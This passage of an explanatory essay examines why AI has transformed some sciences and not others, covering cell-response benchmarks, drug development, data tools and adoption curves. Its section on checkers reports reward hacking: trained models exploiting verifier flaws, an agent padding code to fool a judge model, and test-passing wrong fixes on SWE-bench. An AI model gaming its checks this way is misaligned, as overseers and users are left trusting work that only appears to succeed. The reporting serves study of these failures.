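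The benchmark covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but other studies have found similar results. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, reports that foundation models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as open. CellGemma is a sign of progress. Google reports that it captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple statistical average, and laboratory tests of its predictions identified drugs that make resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immune therapy.

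The best public test is the Virtual Cell Challenge, which the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, modelled on CASP. In the first year, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of how turning down genes would affect a line of human stem cells, after training their models on some examples from the same line. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025), the models did not consistently beat naive baselines on every measure, and almost all were worse than the baseline at predicting the activity of individual genes. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics because it had found no consistent advantage in purely AI-based methods.

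Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task. For each new cell line, entrants were given data only on unmodified cells and had to predict the effects of turning down particular genes. They could train on any other data. Nearly all of the 300 genes in the test had already appeared in public experiments on other cells, so the difficulty was in applying a known effect to an unfamiliar kind of cell.

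The results came out in November, and DeepTech深科技, a Chinese technology outlet, compares the leading entries in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The sequencing company Illumina won with 0.4399 points. The runner-up scored 0.3348, and only 0.0198 points separated second place from seventh. Illumina (2026) credits a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments planned to cover more than 200 disease-related cell lines. Illumina's large lead suggests that the extra data helped, but the contest results cannot separate the effect of the atlas from that of the algorithm.

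A team of two, one of them a fourth-year pharmacy student, took second place using only public data and no pretrained model. They gathered 222 datasets from 128 studies and spent much of their effort making them comparable, because the studies used different laboratory methods and even different names for genes. This work put them just ahead of a company whose model had been trained on more than 37 million cells. Much of the data that cell biology needs may therefore already exist, but in a form that few people can use.

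Even the best entries learned what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each kind different. When researchers turned down the same gene in different kinds of cell, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the responses predicted by the top ten models in the validation round had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. A real perturbation in that round typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little information beyond a measurement in another cell line.

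### More data or better instruments?

Many people in the field think the remedy is more experiments. The chief scientist of Tahoe Therapeutics, a company that measures how cells respond to drugs, calls data "the bottleneck". The company is working with the Arc Institute and the research organisation Biohub on a dataset of more than 120 million cells.

Alex Plesa, who has spent about ten years building predictive models of how human cells age, argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (2026) that more of the same data will not be enough. He says biologists want measurements that are fast enough to follow a cell, gentle enough to keep it alive, and broad enough to cover thousands of variables. Existing instruments meet at most two of these requirements. A researcher can attach glowing labels to proteins and watch a living cell in real time, but the colours start to blend after three or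 four proteins. She can instead measure the activity of thousands of genes, but only once, because the method destroys the cell.

Biologists track how cells change over time by killing a new batch at each time point and joining up the averages. Plesa objects that the average of many paths may be a path that no cell took. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium senses its surroundings, moves and corrects itself within seconds, while gene activity changes over hours. In Plesa's view, some of the most important experiments are impossible at any price, because no instrument can both measure and adjust a cell's state without destroying the cell.

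Plesa's main evidence is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's success in 1952 in working out how nerve cells produce electrical signals. They used a voltage clamp, which measures the voltage across a cell's membrane and continuously feeds in enough current to hold that voltage at a chosen level. The current needed at each moment shows how the channels in the membrane are opening and closing. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations still predict nerve impulses. Plesa thinks the same approach could work for the rest of the cell, but the voltage clamp controls only one variable, and controlling thousands would be much harder.

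A November 2026 study described by Cellular Intelligence, a company developing cell models, independently supports the idea that measurement is part of the problem. Across more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, performance changed logarithmically with the amount of noise in the measurements. Many current methods detect fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules, which show which genes are active, and this limited the cell models. Models of protein sequences performed well despite the error rates of modern sequencing. Proteins may have been easier partly because their sequences are nearly error-free and a single snapshot of a folded protein captures most of what a structural biologist wants to know.

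However, the study concerns noisy measurements, which better versions of today's methods could improve, whereas Plesa wants a new kind of instrument. His argument is also strongest for people who want to steer an individual cell. A drug developer choosing a target may need only the average response of many cells, which existing experiments measure. The company with the largest collection of current data won the 2026 challenge very clearly, which would be surprising if more data of that kind were useless. Plausibly, more of this data still reduces the error in predicting average responses, while the error for individual cells will stay high without new instruments.

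### Drug development

Chemists can already use AI to design better molecules. In a blind contest called AIntibody, 29 organisations submitted antibody designs, which independent laboratories made and tested. The winning design in one task bound its target about 2,000 times more tightly than the antibody it started from, according to Aureka (2026), the company that designed it. The target, part of the virus that causes COVID-19, is one of the most studied proteins in the world, and the organisers also gave entrants data from laboratory screening.

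It is much harder to find out which protein a drug should act on. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a late-2026 column by David Wainer, borrows an analogy from Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company Insitro, in which a drug is a key and its target is a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials do so because they fit the wrong lock. For many diseases, nobody knows which proteins cause the illness, so a model has no large set of right answers to learn from.

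Better drug design may even make companies crowd around the targets they already know. Bruce Booth, an investor in computational drug discovery, counts more than 100 drug programmes for each of the eight most popular targets and expects AI to make the crowding worse.

The decisive test of a drug is also slow. AlphaFold's developers could compare a prediction with a known structure at once, but a drug company has to test its product in patients, which may take years. Developers can therefore train several new generations of models before they get much trial data to learn from. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in 2026 without having tested a medicine in people. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said in January that he expected the first human trials to begin by the end of the year, but weeks before the year ended the company said only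 that it was preparing for them.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, thinks that within a decade AI could cut the average time needed to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight. He also hopes it could raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%. If companies tested as many drugs in humans as they do now, patients would get 50% more new medicines, but 88% of the drugs tested would still fail.

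Narasimhan is well informed about drug development and has reasons to be optimistic about AI: Novartis works with Isomorphic, and he sits on the board of the AI company Anthropic. Yet his forecast is far more modest than Hassabis's suggestion that AI could help cure all diseases within ten years. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can discover new drug targets. Designing drugs faster would not, by itself, prevent most of the failures or eliminate most of the waiting.

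### Life outcomes

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known case of poor predictions despite rich data. Sociologists had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, interviewing their families repeatedly from birth. In 2017 Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton University, and his colleagues invited other researchers to use the records up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The data covered 4,242 families, with almost 13,000 variables for each.

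The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and published the results in 2020. They scored predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex machine learning models did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables that a sociologist had chosen in advance.

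The data were still poor in one respect, because entrants could train on only about 2,100 families and had far more variables than examples. Their failure does not prove that a larger survey would have failed too. Later work with much more data has had some success. In 2023 Danish and American researchers described life2vec, a transformer trained on health, work and income registers covering about six million people in Denmark. It predicted which adults would die within four years, scoring about 11% higher than the best alternative method. But an early death often follows years of recorded illness, which makes it easier to predict than a teenager's grades or an eviction.

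Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, interviewed 40 of the families to look for the causes of the errors. In a 2024 paper, they separated learning error, which data from more families would reduce, from irreducible error, which comes from things the survey did not measure and events that had not yet happened. A survey of nine-year-olds cannot record a parent's illness or a helpful teacher five years later. Researchers could reduce the error from unmeasured things by asking better questions, but nobody knows how large that part is.

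### What separates the successes from the failures

| Field | Main data | Wait for a decisive check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 100,000 different proteins | Weeks, in CASP | Near-experimental accuracy for most proteins |
| Weather | Hourly global records since 1940 | Days | Learned models in routine use |
| Cell responses | Hundreds of millions of cells, most of them undisturbed | One laboratory experiment | Modest gains over simple statistics |
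| Drug development | Many molecules, few well-understood targets | Years | Faster design, most trials still fail |
| Life outcomes | Thousands of variables on 4,242 families | Years | Slightly better than a four-variable regression |

Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting had data on what people wanted to predict. The Protein Data Bank pairs sequences with shapes, and a weather reanalysis contains each day's weather followed by the next day's. Most cell data lack the perturbation, and most drug data lack the patient's response. In both successful fields, the model's inputs also largely determine the answer, at least for a protein's usual shape and the next few days of weather. The Fragile Families survey recorded the outcomes that entrants had to predict, but a child's circumstances at nine leave much undecided at 15. More data of the same kind cannot make up for missing measurements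 or for inputs that leave the outcome undecided.

Five cases are too few to test this properly, and they have the same selection problem as Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs. AlphaFold and weather forecasting are famous for succeeding, and the Fragile Families Challenge for failing. People may also call a field's data mature only after a model has worked. In early 2018, an observer could have examined nearly the same protein archive that AlphaFold 2 later learned from, but would also have seen that nobody had solved the problem in more than twenty years of CASP contests.

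## What do tools add once the data exist?

A field can have good data for years before machine learning changes it, as structural biology and weather forecasting did. Part of the delay can come from waiting for better algorithms, but people also need tools to turn data into results. Software frameworks reduce the skill needed to train or use a model. Interfaces let people and programs retrieve the right records from a database. Checkers and simulators give fast feedback, which developers use to train models and users need in order to trust the results.

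### Software that lowers the skill needed

Training a neural network requires repeatedly calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. A researcher who writes a network from scratch must use calculus to derive formulas for these effects, code them, and write more code to run the calculations on graphics processors, the chips that make training fast enough to be practical. A software library called a framework does this work. The researcher describes the network, often in a few dozen lines of code, and the framework calculates the effect of each parameter through a process called automatic differentiation.

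Researchers once relied mainly on commercial packages such as Matlab or on programs from individual universities, according to *70 years of machine learning in geoscience in review* (2020). The review says the shift to free libraries, including Torch in 2002 and Theano in 2007, contributed directly to the growth of machine learning in the earth sciences. Google released its framework TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook's PyTorch soon followed. *PyTorch* (2019) explains that most frameworks since 2014 have worked in Python, a language many scientists already used. *Medical Deep Learning* (2020) attributes deep learning's rapid spread in medicine partly to the fact that doctors could now apply it without an in-depth education in computer science. Scientists also built their own software on these frameworks. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (2023), science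 accounts for 13.4% of the packages that depend on TensorFlow and 9.3% of those that depend on PyTorch.

The release of TensorFlow was close to a natural experiment, because few people expected Google to give the software away. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) used LinkedIn profiles to compare companies that already employed people with AI skills to those that did not, before and after the release. Among firms with assets that complement AI, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with a rise of about $11 million in market value, but productivity did not rise at the same time. Rock interprets this to mean that cheaper skills made the firms' existing know-how and processes more valuable.

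That supports the intermediate view, since those who had already made complementary investments gained most from a free tool. But it is evidence of investors' expectations, not of impact, and investors had other reasons to reassess AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four months after the release. Rock found no similar effect for related skills, but that test cannot rule out general enthusiasm for AI as the cause.

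With frameworks, researchers still had to choose a network design and training settings, and many needed help from computer scientists, according to *This Time Is Different* (2026). Chat interfaces removed most of these demands, and virtually any researcher could use ChatGPT as soon as it came out, according to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026). However, a chat interface only gives access to what a model can already do. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that 1.1% of scientific papers in 2024 used large pretrained models without changes and 0.3% customised them, so a sizeable minority of users needed more than the models' existing abilities.

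Frameworks and chat interfaces reach every field at the same time, so they can help explain why adoption speeds up in many fields at once, but not why some fields gain more than others. Data interfaces and tools for checking results differ much more between fields.

### The NCBI Virus experiment

Virologists have an enormous public archive of viral genetic sequences that is hard to search with a program. NCBI Virus, a website from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, searches several linked databases of these sequences. Researchers can filter the records by properties such as host, place, date and length, but many of the filters are missing from the APIs, which programs use to request data. With a few clicks on the website, a virologist can get every sequence of the COVID-19 virus released in 2025 that contains the surface protein. The standard way to do this with a program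 is to download 284 gigabytes and discard nearly all of it.

In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents answer queries about viral sequence data. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, in this case by searching the web and running code. The test used 120 queries covering 40 pathogens. Nearly half the queries came from a laboratory team that develops diagnostic tests. One query asked for the number of Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa from 2020 to 2025, and harder ones combined up to nine filters. The researchers found the correct answers by running the queries by hand on the sequence database's website. Each of six agents tried every query three times, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

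The team had built a tool called gget virus with NCBI staff. It repeated the test after telling the agents to use the tool and giving them instructions for it. The tool is deterministic, so the same query on the same database always returns the same records. It usually starts by downloading only short descriptions of the records. It applies the filters that the APIs support, applies the rest itself, and fetches sequences only for the records that remain. If a download fails partway, it retries with a different batch size.

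| Agent | Correct without the tool | Correct with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (a biology agent running Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Without the tool, the agents often interpreted a query correctly but failed to carry it out. One API delivers at most 1,000 records at a time, and agents often stopped partway through a long download. Some information was also in unexpected places. Three influenza records from Korea have an empty location field and list only "Asia" as the region, so the country appears only in the virus's name. With the tool, the most common remaining mistake was applying a second, incorrect filter to correct results. GPT-5.2-pro did not use the tool in 25 runs, despite being instructed to.

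Laura Luebbert, one of the project's leaders, describes the harm such errors can do. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 sequences for an Ebola query, then 15 and then 5 when the query was repeated. The correct number was 266. Researchers use these sequences to estimate when an outbreak began. The full set gives a start date of January 2014 for the West African epidemic, the set of 106 gives April 2014, and one of the smaller sets gives 1922. The April date is the most dangerous of the wrong answers because it looks plausible.

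The experiment is close to a controlled test of tool maturity because the records, agents and questions stayed the same and only how the agents accessed the data changed. In most historical cases, data, algorithms and computing power improved together. The tool raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 76 points, slightly more than the 74 points by which it trailed GPT-5.5 without the tool. The stronger agent also benefited. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, a larger proportional drop than Sonnet 4's fall from 83.1% to 7.2%.

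However, the experiment covered one database and one type of task, and better retrieval does not prove that virologists will discover more. The correct answers came from the NCBI Virus website, whose behaviour the tool copies, so the test measured agreement with the site and not the accuracy of its records. The same team built the tool, wrote the queries and revised the tool's instructions to suit agents. It also excluded runs that failed or gave no usable number, including 16 of GPT-5.5's 360 unaided runs. Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for the tests, though neither has an obvious interest in a result that makes the choice of model matter less.

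### The "verifier's law"

A better interface helps people use an existing model, while a checker can also help create a better one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that many problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. He proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

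Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what counts as a good answer, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects real quality, and the checker can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Google's AlphaEvolve, which guesses repeatedly and improves on the guesses that score best, works on problems with all five, such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones. By contrast, anyone can quickly invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but learning whether it is good for people would take years.

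How easily an answer can be checked depends partly on tools. Reading through a program to see whether it is correct is slow, but a computer can run a good set of test cases in seconds. A field can therefore make its problems easier for AI by building such tools in advance, even though the problems themselves are no simpler.

Recent experience fits this idea fairly well. Most recent discoveries made with AI have come where checking is fast, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), and mathematicians, who have proof assistants, have seen some of the biggest changes. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a similar argument in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*.

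Wei's main evidence, that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, is weaker because, as he points out, a benchmark rarely becomes popular unless it is easy to score. Weather forecasting, one of Mukunda's examples, is also problematic because GraphCast's fast feedback came from past weather records, not from a separate checker.

### How a checker trains a model, and what goes wrong

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

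advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing attempt about −0.6. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to write a sample solution or grade the attempts, so training can continue as long as there are suitable problems and computers to run it.

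The weakness is that training strengthens whatever the checker accepts. Code can pass the available tests yet fail on inputs that the tests omit, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. If a checker's mistakes are random, they mostly slow learning down. Gupta and Joshi explain that the strength of the learning signal is then roughly proportional to

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

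A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a *J* of 0.7, so the model should learn at about 70% of the normal speed. Some models can learn from much less accurate rewards. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which cuts *J* to 0.2. A small Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% with correct rewards, but a Llama model's performance collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

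Checker mistakes that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage. In an arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. In another case, the checker was a language model that tended to approve answers beginning with phrases typical of careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:".

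Developers can repair some of these faults. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its answers with more and more complicated code until the model judging them passed them by mistake. An extra check on style stopped this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a checker with deliberately awkward inputs before training begins. A field that wants to use this method therefore needs a checker that covers most of what people in the field care about. Otherwise, the model may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the job.

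### Why software was ready

Programmers had built themselves unusually good tools long before language models could write useful code. Version control records every change to a program, usually with a note on its purpose. Package managers install the exact versions of other software that a program needs, so someone can run an old project years later. Automated tests show whether a change works and whether it breaks anything else.

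AI developers could turn these records into exercises with little extra work. SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI coding, takes real problems from open-source projects and restores the code to its state before the fix. As Epoch AI explains, a model reads the code and a description of the problem, then writes its own fix. A computer runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The projects' developers had already written these tests, so nobody has to grade the answers by hand. A similar procedure can produce problems for reinforcement learning.

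Luebbert argues that tools like these are why coding agents have advanced much faster than agents for biology, where databases are inconsistent and few checks are both simple and meaningful. This is plausible, but coding had other advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Programmers had put a vast amount of code online, companies were willing to pay for coding assistants, and AI researchers could easily spot a model's mistakes because they write programs themselves.

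Even in software, the tests miss a lot. Gupta and Joshi report that a system built to cheat could find a known-wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of SWE-bench, even though Epoch AI estimates that only 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

The research group METR (2026) studied how many AI-written fixes would be good enough for real projects. Four experienced maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed automatic tests, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on what AI can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. But the test scores did overstate how useful those agents were.

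### Could better models do without these tools?

If tools mainly make up for weak models, they should matter less as models improve. In the virus experiment, accuracy without the tool rose from 17% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to 91% for GPT-5.5, although the database was no easier to use. The single-technology view predicts this result. Luebbert can easily imagine that the benefit of tools like hers will soon approach zero.

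A chemistry experiment by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Chemists measure the purity of a compound with an instrument that stores its results in an undocumented format, which people normally open with the manufacturer's software. Claude Opus 5 received only the raw file and a short request. It worked out the format and confirmed the result by reproducing the totals that the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. Within 19 minutes of starting, it put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. This is a clear case of a general model making up for a missing interface, although Claude still needed a way to check its work, which the recorded totals happened to provide. The experiment used a single routine sample, and Anthropic sells the model.

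Anthropic's other experiment made heavy use of specialist tools. Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets, and outside laboratories confirmed that it had succeeded for 14. It ran publicly available models that specialists already use to design proteins and predict their structures. It also screened the designs by computer to choose which ones to send for laboratory tests that take weeks. Of the 1,320 designs tested, 354 worked. That is a high success rate for this kind of work, but nearly three-quarters of the designs that had passed the computer screening still failed.

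Luebbert replies that an agent that can work through a confusing database may still be too slow, too expensive or too hard to audit for routine science. Small error rates also add up. If a study needs ten separate retrievals and the errors are independent, an agent that is right 91.3% of the time will get all ten right only about 40% of the time. At 99.7% accuracy, that rises to about 97%. Repeating the search may not reveal the mistakes, because GPT-5.5 gave almost the same count each time, whether or not it was right. With gget virus, a scientist also gets a record of the exact query and the software version, so a colleague can repeat the search without an AI model.

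Stronger models may use such tools on their own. In one of its unaided runs, GPT-5.5 found and used gget virus without being prompted. It got that question right on that attempt and wrong on the other two.

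## Has machine learning spread through research in waves?

Fields should have adopted machine learning at widely different times if the timing depended on their own data and tools, but in waves if it depended on a technology they shared. Bibliometricians, who study research by counting publications, have searched many millions of papers for signs of machine learning, and their counts can help distinguish these two patterns. Researchers usually interpret such counts using an approach that comes from a study of maize.

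### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

The use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few people try it, many follow, and growth slows as the remaining non-users become scarce. The most common formula for this is the logistic curve:

*P* = *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *b*·*t*)))

Here *P* is the share of users at time *t*, and *K* is the ceiling, the share that the technology eventually reaches. The speed of the change is *b*, and *a* sets when it starts by moving the whole curve earlier or later. At any moment, growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the distance left to the ceiling. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*b* years.

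In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted this curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in 31 American states. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines of corn, and the best crosses yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn. He dated the start of adoption in each state to the year hybrid planting reached 10% of its ceiling.

| State | Start | Speed (*b*) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
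|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Southern farmers started late because they had to wait for suitable seed. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) points out that good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but the South only in the mid-1940s. Hybrid corn was "a method of inventing" rather than a single product, so breeders had to develop seed separately for each locality. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit. A researcher in Connecticut had made hybrid seed practical in 1918, but the business took off in the Corn Belt, which had far more customers. Public research could change this order. Wisconsin and Minnesota got hybrids earlier than their market size would suggest because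 their state experiment stations had started breeding early.

The size of the gain explained much of the difference in how quickly farmers adopted hybrids. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so a farmer in Iowa, where yields were already high, gained more bushels per acre than one in Georgia and had more reason to switch. In some dry western areas, hybrids were profitable only on the best or irrigated land, which limited the share of land planted with them.

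This history fits the intermediate view of machine learning better than the other two. The general method was available to everyone, but each region needed its own seed, much as a field may need its own data and tools. Hybrids also transferred to some extent. A hybrid bred for one place was more likely to grow well to the east or west, where the growing season was about as long, than to the north or south, and adoption spread faster to the east and west.

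A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling assumes the technology doesn't improve, but better hybrids could raise the ceiling. In a later retrospective, Griliches named rising quality and falling prices as major driving forces of adoption. Machine learning has improved much faster than corn did, so a flattening curve may mean only that people have finished adopting one version of it.

### One wave or many separate curves?

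A rising total for science as a whole does not show whether fields adopted machine learning at the same time. Suppose ten equally large fields each take 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of the same ceiling. If they all start at once, the total also takes 4.4 years. If each starts two years after the previous one, the total takes about 16 years and climbs almost in a straight line for most of that time. The total could also rise this slowly if all ten fields started together and each changed slowly.

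Rapid growth in the total doesn't settle the question either, because the early part of any S-curve is nearly exponential and a few large fields can dominate the sum. A better test is to plot each field separately and compare when the curves bend upwards. Even if many fields sped up at the same time, the cause could be a better model, free software, a new source of funding or more authors mentioning "AI" in their abstracts.

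### The acceleration after 2015

In *Oil & Water?* (2024), Duede, Dolan and colleagues searched the abstracts of roughly 80 million English-language papers in 20 fields for terms associated with modern AI. From 1985 to 2022, the share of papers containing such a term grew about thirteenfold, to nearly 9%. The share rose in every field and was already rising well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Duede and colleagues describe engagement with AI as increasing "rapidly everywhere at once".

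Duede and colleagues also checked whether AI papers were concentrated in a few specialist journals. For each field they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if AI papers make up the same share of every journal and approaches 1 if a single journal has them all. Inequality fell in every field, so AI papers were spreading through the existing journals and not just filling new ones. But in 16 of the 20 fields, the content of AI papers became less similar to that of the field's other papers. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell a paper that uses AI from one that develops it or discusses its ethics.

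Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, tried to separate works that use AI from works that only discuss it. They gave a language model the abstracts of 227 million works published between 1960 and 2024. The model copied out any sentences about the study's methods, then listed the methods and labelled each one as AI or not. When people checked a sample of 911 abstracts, 83% of the works the model had marked as using AI did use it, and the model had found 96% of the works that used AI. For each of 46 fields, the researchers calculated the share of works using AI among all works that reported any method.

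Their results show that AI use began to grow at different times across fields, then accelerated at about the same time. In the physical sciences and engineering, it began to grow steadily in the late 1980s and was about 1% in the 1990s. Most fields began sustained growth later than the broad domain they belong to, and for roughly a decade a few leading fields raised the averages. Growth then accelerated in the physical sciences and engineering around 2015 and in the life, health and social sciences around 2016. In recent years, growth has looked exponential in almost every field.

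Mathematics was the main exception, and energy research was a weaker one. Even in these two fields, the share of works using AI at least quadrupled between 2005 and 2024. The series also ends before the sudden change in mathematics in 2026, so a field that seems to have missed a wave may just be late. Control and systems engineering was the only field whose share did not quadruple; it grew 2.9-fold. The field was one of the earliest adopters and still had the second-highest share in 2024, so it had less room to grow.

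Dozens of fields are unlikely to have all finished building their own databases within a year or two of each other, so their shared acceleration suggests a common cause. Better methods are a plausible candidate because AlexNet succeeded in 2012, and so are easier tools, because TensorFlow was released in late 2015. The timing is not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

Use of AI methods accelerated at similar times across fields but reached very different levels. In 2024 these methods appeared in 10.7% of works in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. Computer science reached 23.5%, while education and ecology stayed below 1%. A shared technology could explain the similar timing, and local conditions could explain the different levels. The ceilings, in Griliches's terms,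 are not yet known, because Castro-Torres and colleagues saw no sign of growth levelling off in any field.

The wave was real but probably smaller than counts based on abstracts imply. The researchers compared abstracts with the methods sections of about 348,000 articles in the journal PLOS ONE. AI methods appeared in the abstracts of 1.1% of articles up to 2019 and 4.6% of those from 2020 to 2024, a fourfold rise. In the methods sections, the share only slightly more than doubled, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Scientists had evidently been using AI before 2020 without mentioning it in their abstracts, and later they mentioned it more often. Castro-Torres and colleagues think that methods reporting became more standardised. AI may also have become a better selling point.

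AI use also remained concentrated on a few topics within fields. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI-based works about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other works. This is compatible with the even spread across journals that Duede and colleagues found, because many journals can publish work on the same few topics. Between a third and a half of the AI-based works also reported using linear models, the standard statistical method for relating an outcome to several variables, compared with about a quarter of works that used only non-AI methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet transformed how most fields do research. The overlap with linear models is weak evidence for that, since careful researchers often run a simple model to check whether a more complicated one is worth using.

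### Did generative AI start a second wave?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, may have started another wave. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million papers. They describe one wave from 2015 to 2021 and another after 2022. Deep learning spread in the first wave, led by convolutional neural networks, which are especially good at analysing images. These networks levelled off and then declined after 2021, while large language models grew steeply.

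The two waves required different data from a field. Researchers who used a convolutional network usually trained it on their own examples, so a field without labelled images could do little with one. Someone who uses ChatGPT writes a prompt and relies on a model that a company has already trained. Méndez Isla and colleagues worry that other scientists cannot inspect or replicate such work. But fields that lack their own data should also find it easier, at least to get started. The first wave could therefore depend on data maturity even though its timing was shared across fields, while the second should reach fields that the first largely missed.

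The boundary between the waves is not very sharp. Convolutional networks declined as a share of machine learning papers, but the number of papers about them could still have risen. The transformer, on which the later models rely, dates from 2017, the middle of the first wave. The record may be better described as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each technique, with a total that kept rising as one technique replaced another.

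The total also depends on an unusually broad definition, which includes logistic and linear regression. These statistical techniques are much older than the current interest in AI and together make up about 18% of the mentions, counted by paper. Over half of the papers come from computer science and engineering, so the overall curve is weak evidence about smaller fields. But the researchers also plotted the four broad domains separately, and the share of papers that mentioned machine learning jumped in all of them around 2015. That agrees with the results of Castro-Torres and colleagues, although both teams used the OpenAlex database, and any errors in it would affect both studies.

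*This Time Is Different*, a January 2026 analysis of 4.8 million papers, makes the strongest case that generative AI has spread differently. It compares deep learning, natural language processing (older methods for analysing text by computer) and generative AI. For each, the analysis fits the curve

number of papers in year *t* = *a*·*b*^*t*

where *b* is the factor by which the number grows each year. This is exponential growth with no ceiling, so *a* and *b* do not mean the same as in the logistic curve.

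| | Deep learning | Language processing | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted growth per year | 12.5–18.1% | 19.4–20.8% | 33.3–69.2% |
| First year of the fit | 1995–2005 | 1995–2005 | 2010–2018 |
| Fastest growth in any period | about 50% | about 40% | about 90% |

At these fitted rates, the number of deep learning papers doubles every 4 to 6 years, and the number of generative AI papers doubles every 1.5 to 2.5 years. In the humanities, which had made little use of the two earlier methods, papers on generative AI outnumbered papers on those two combined in 2024.

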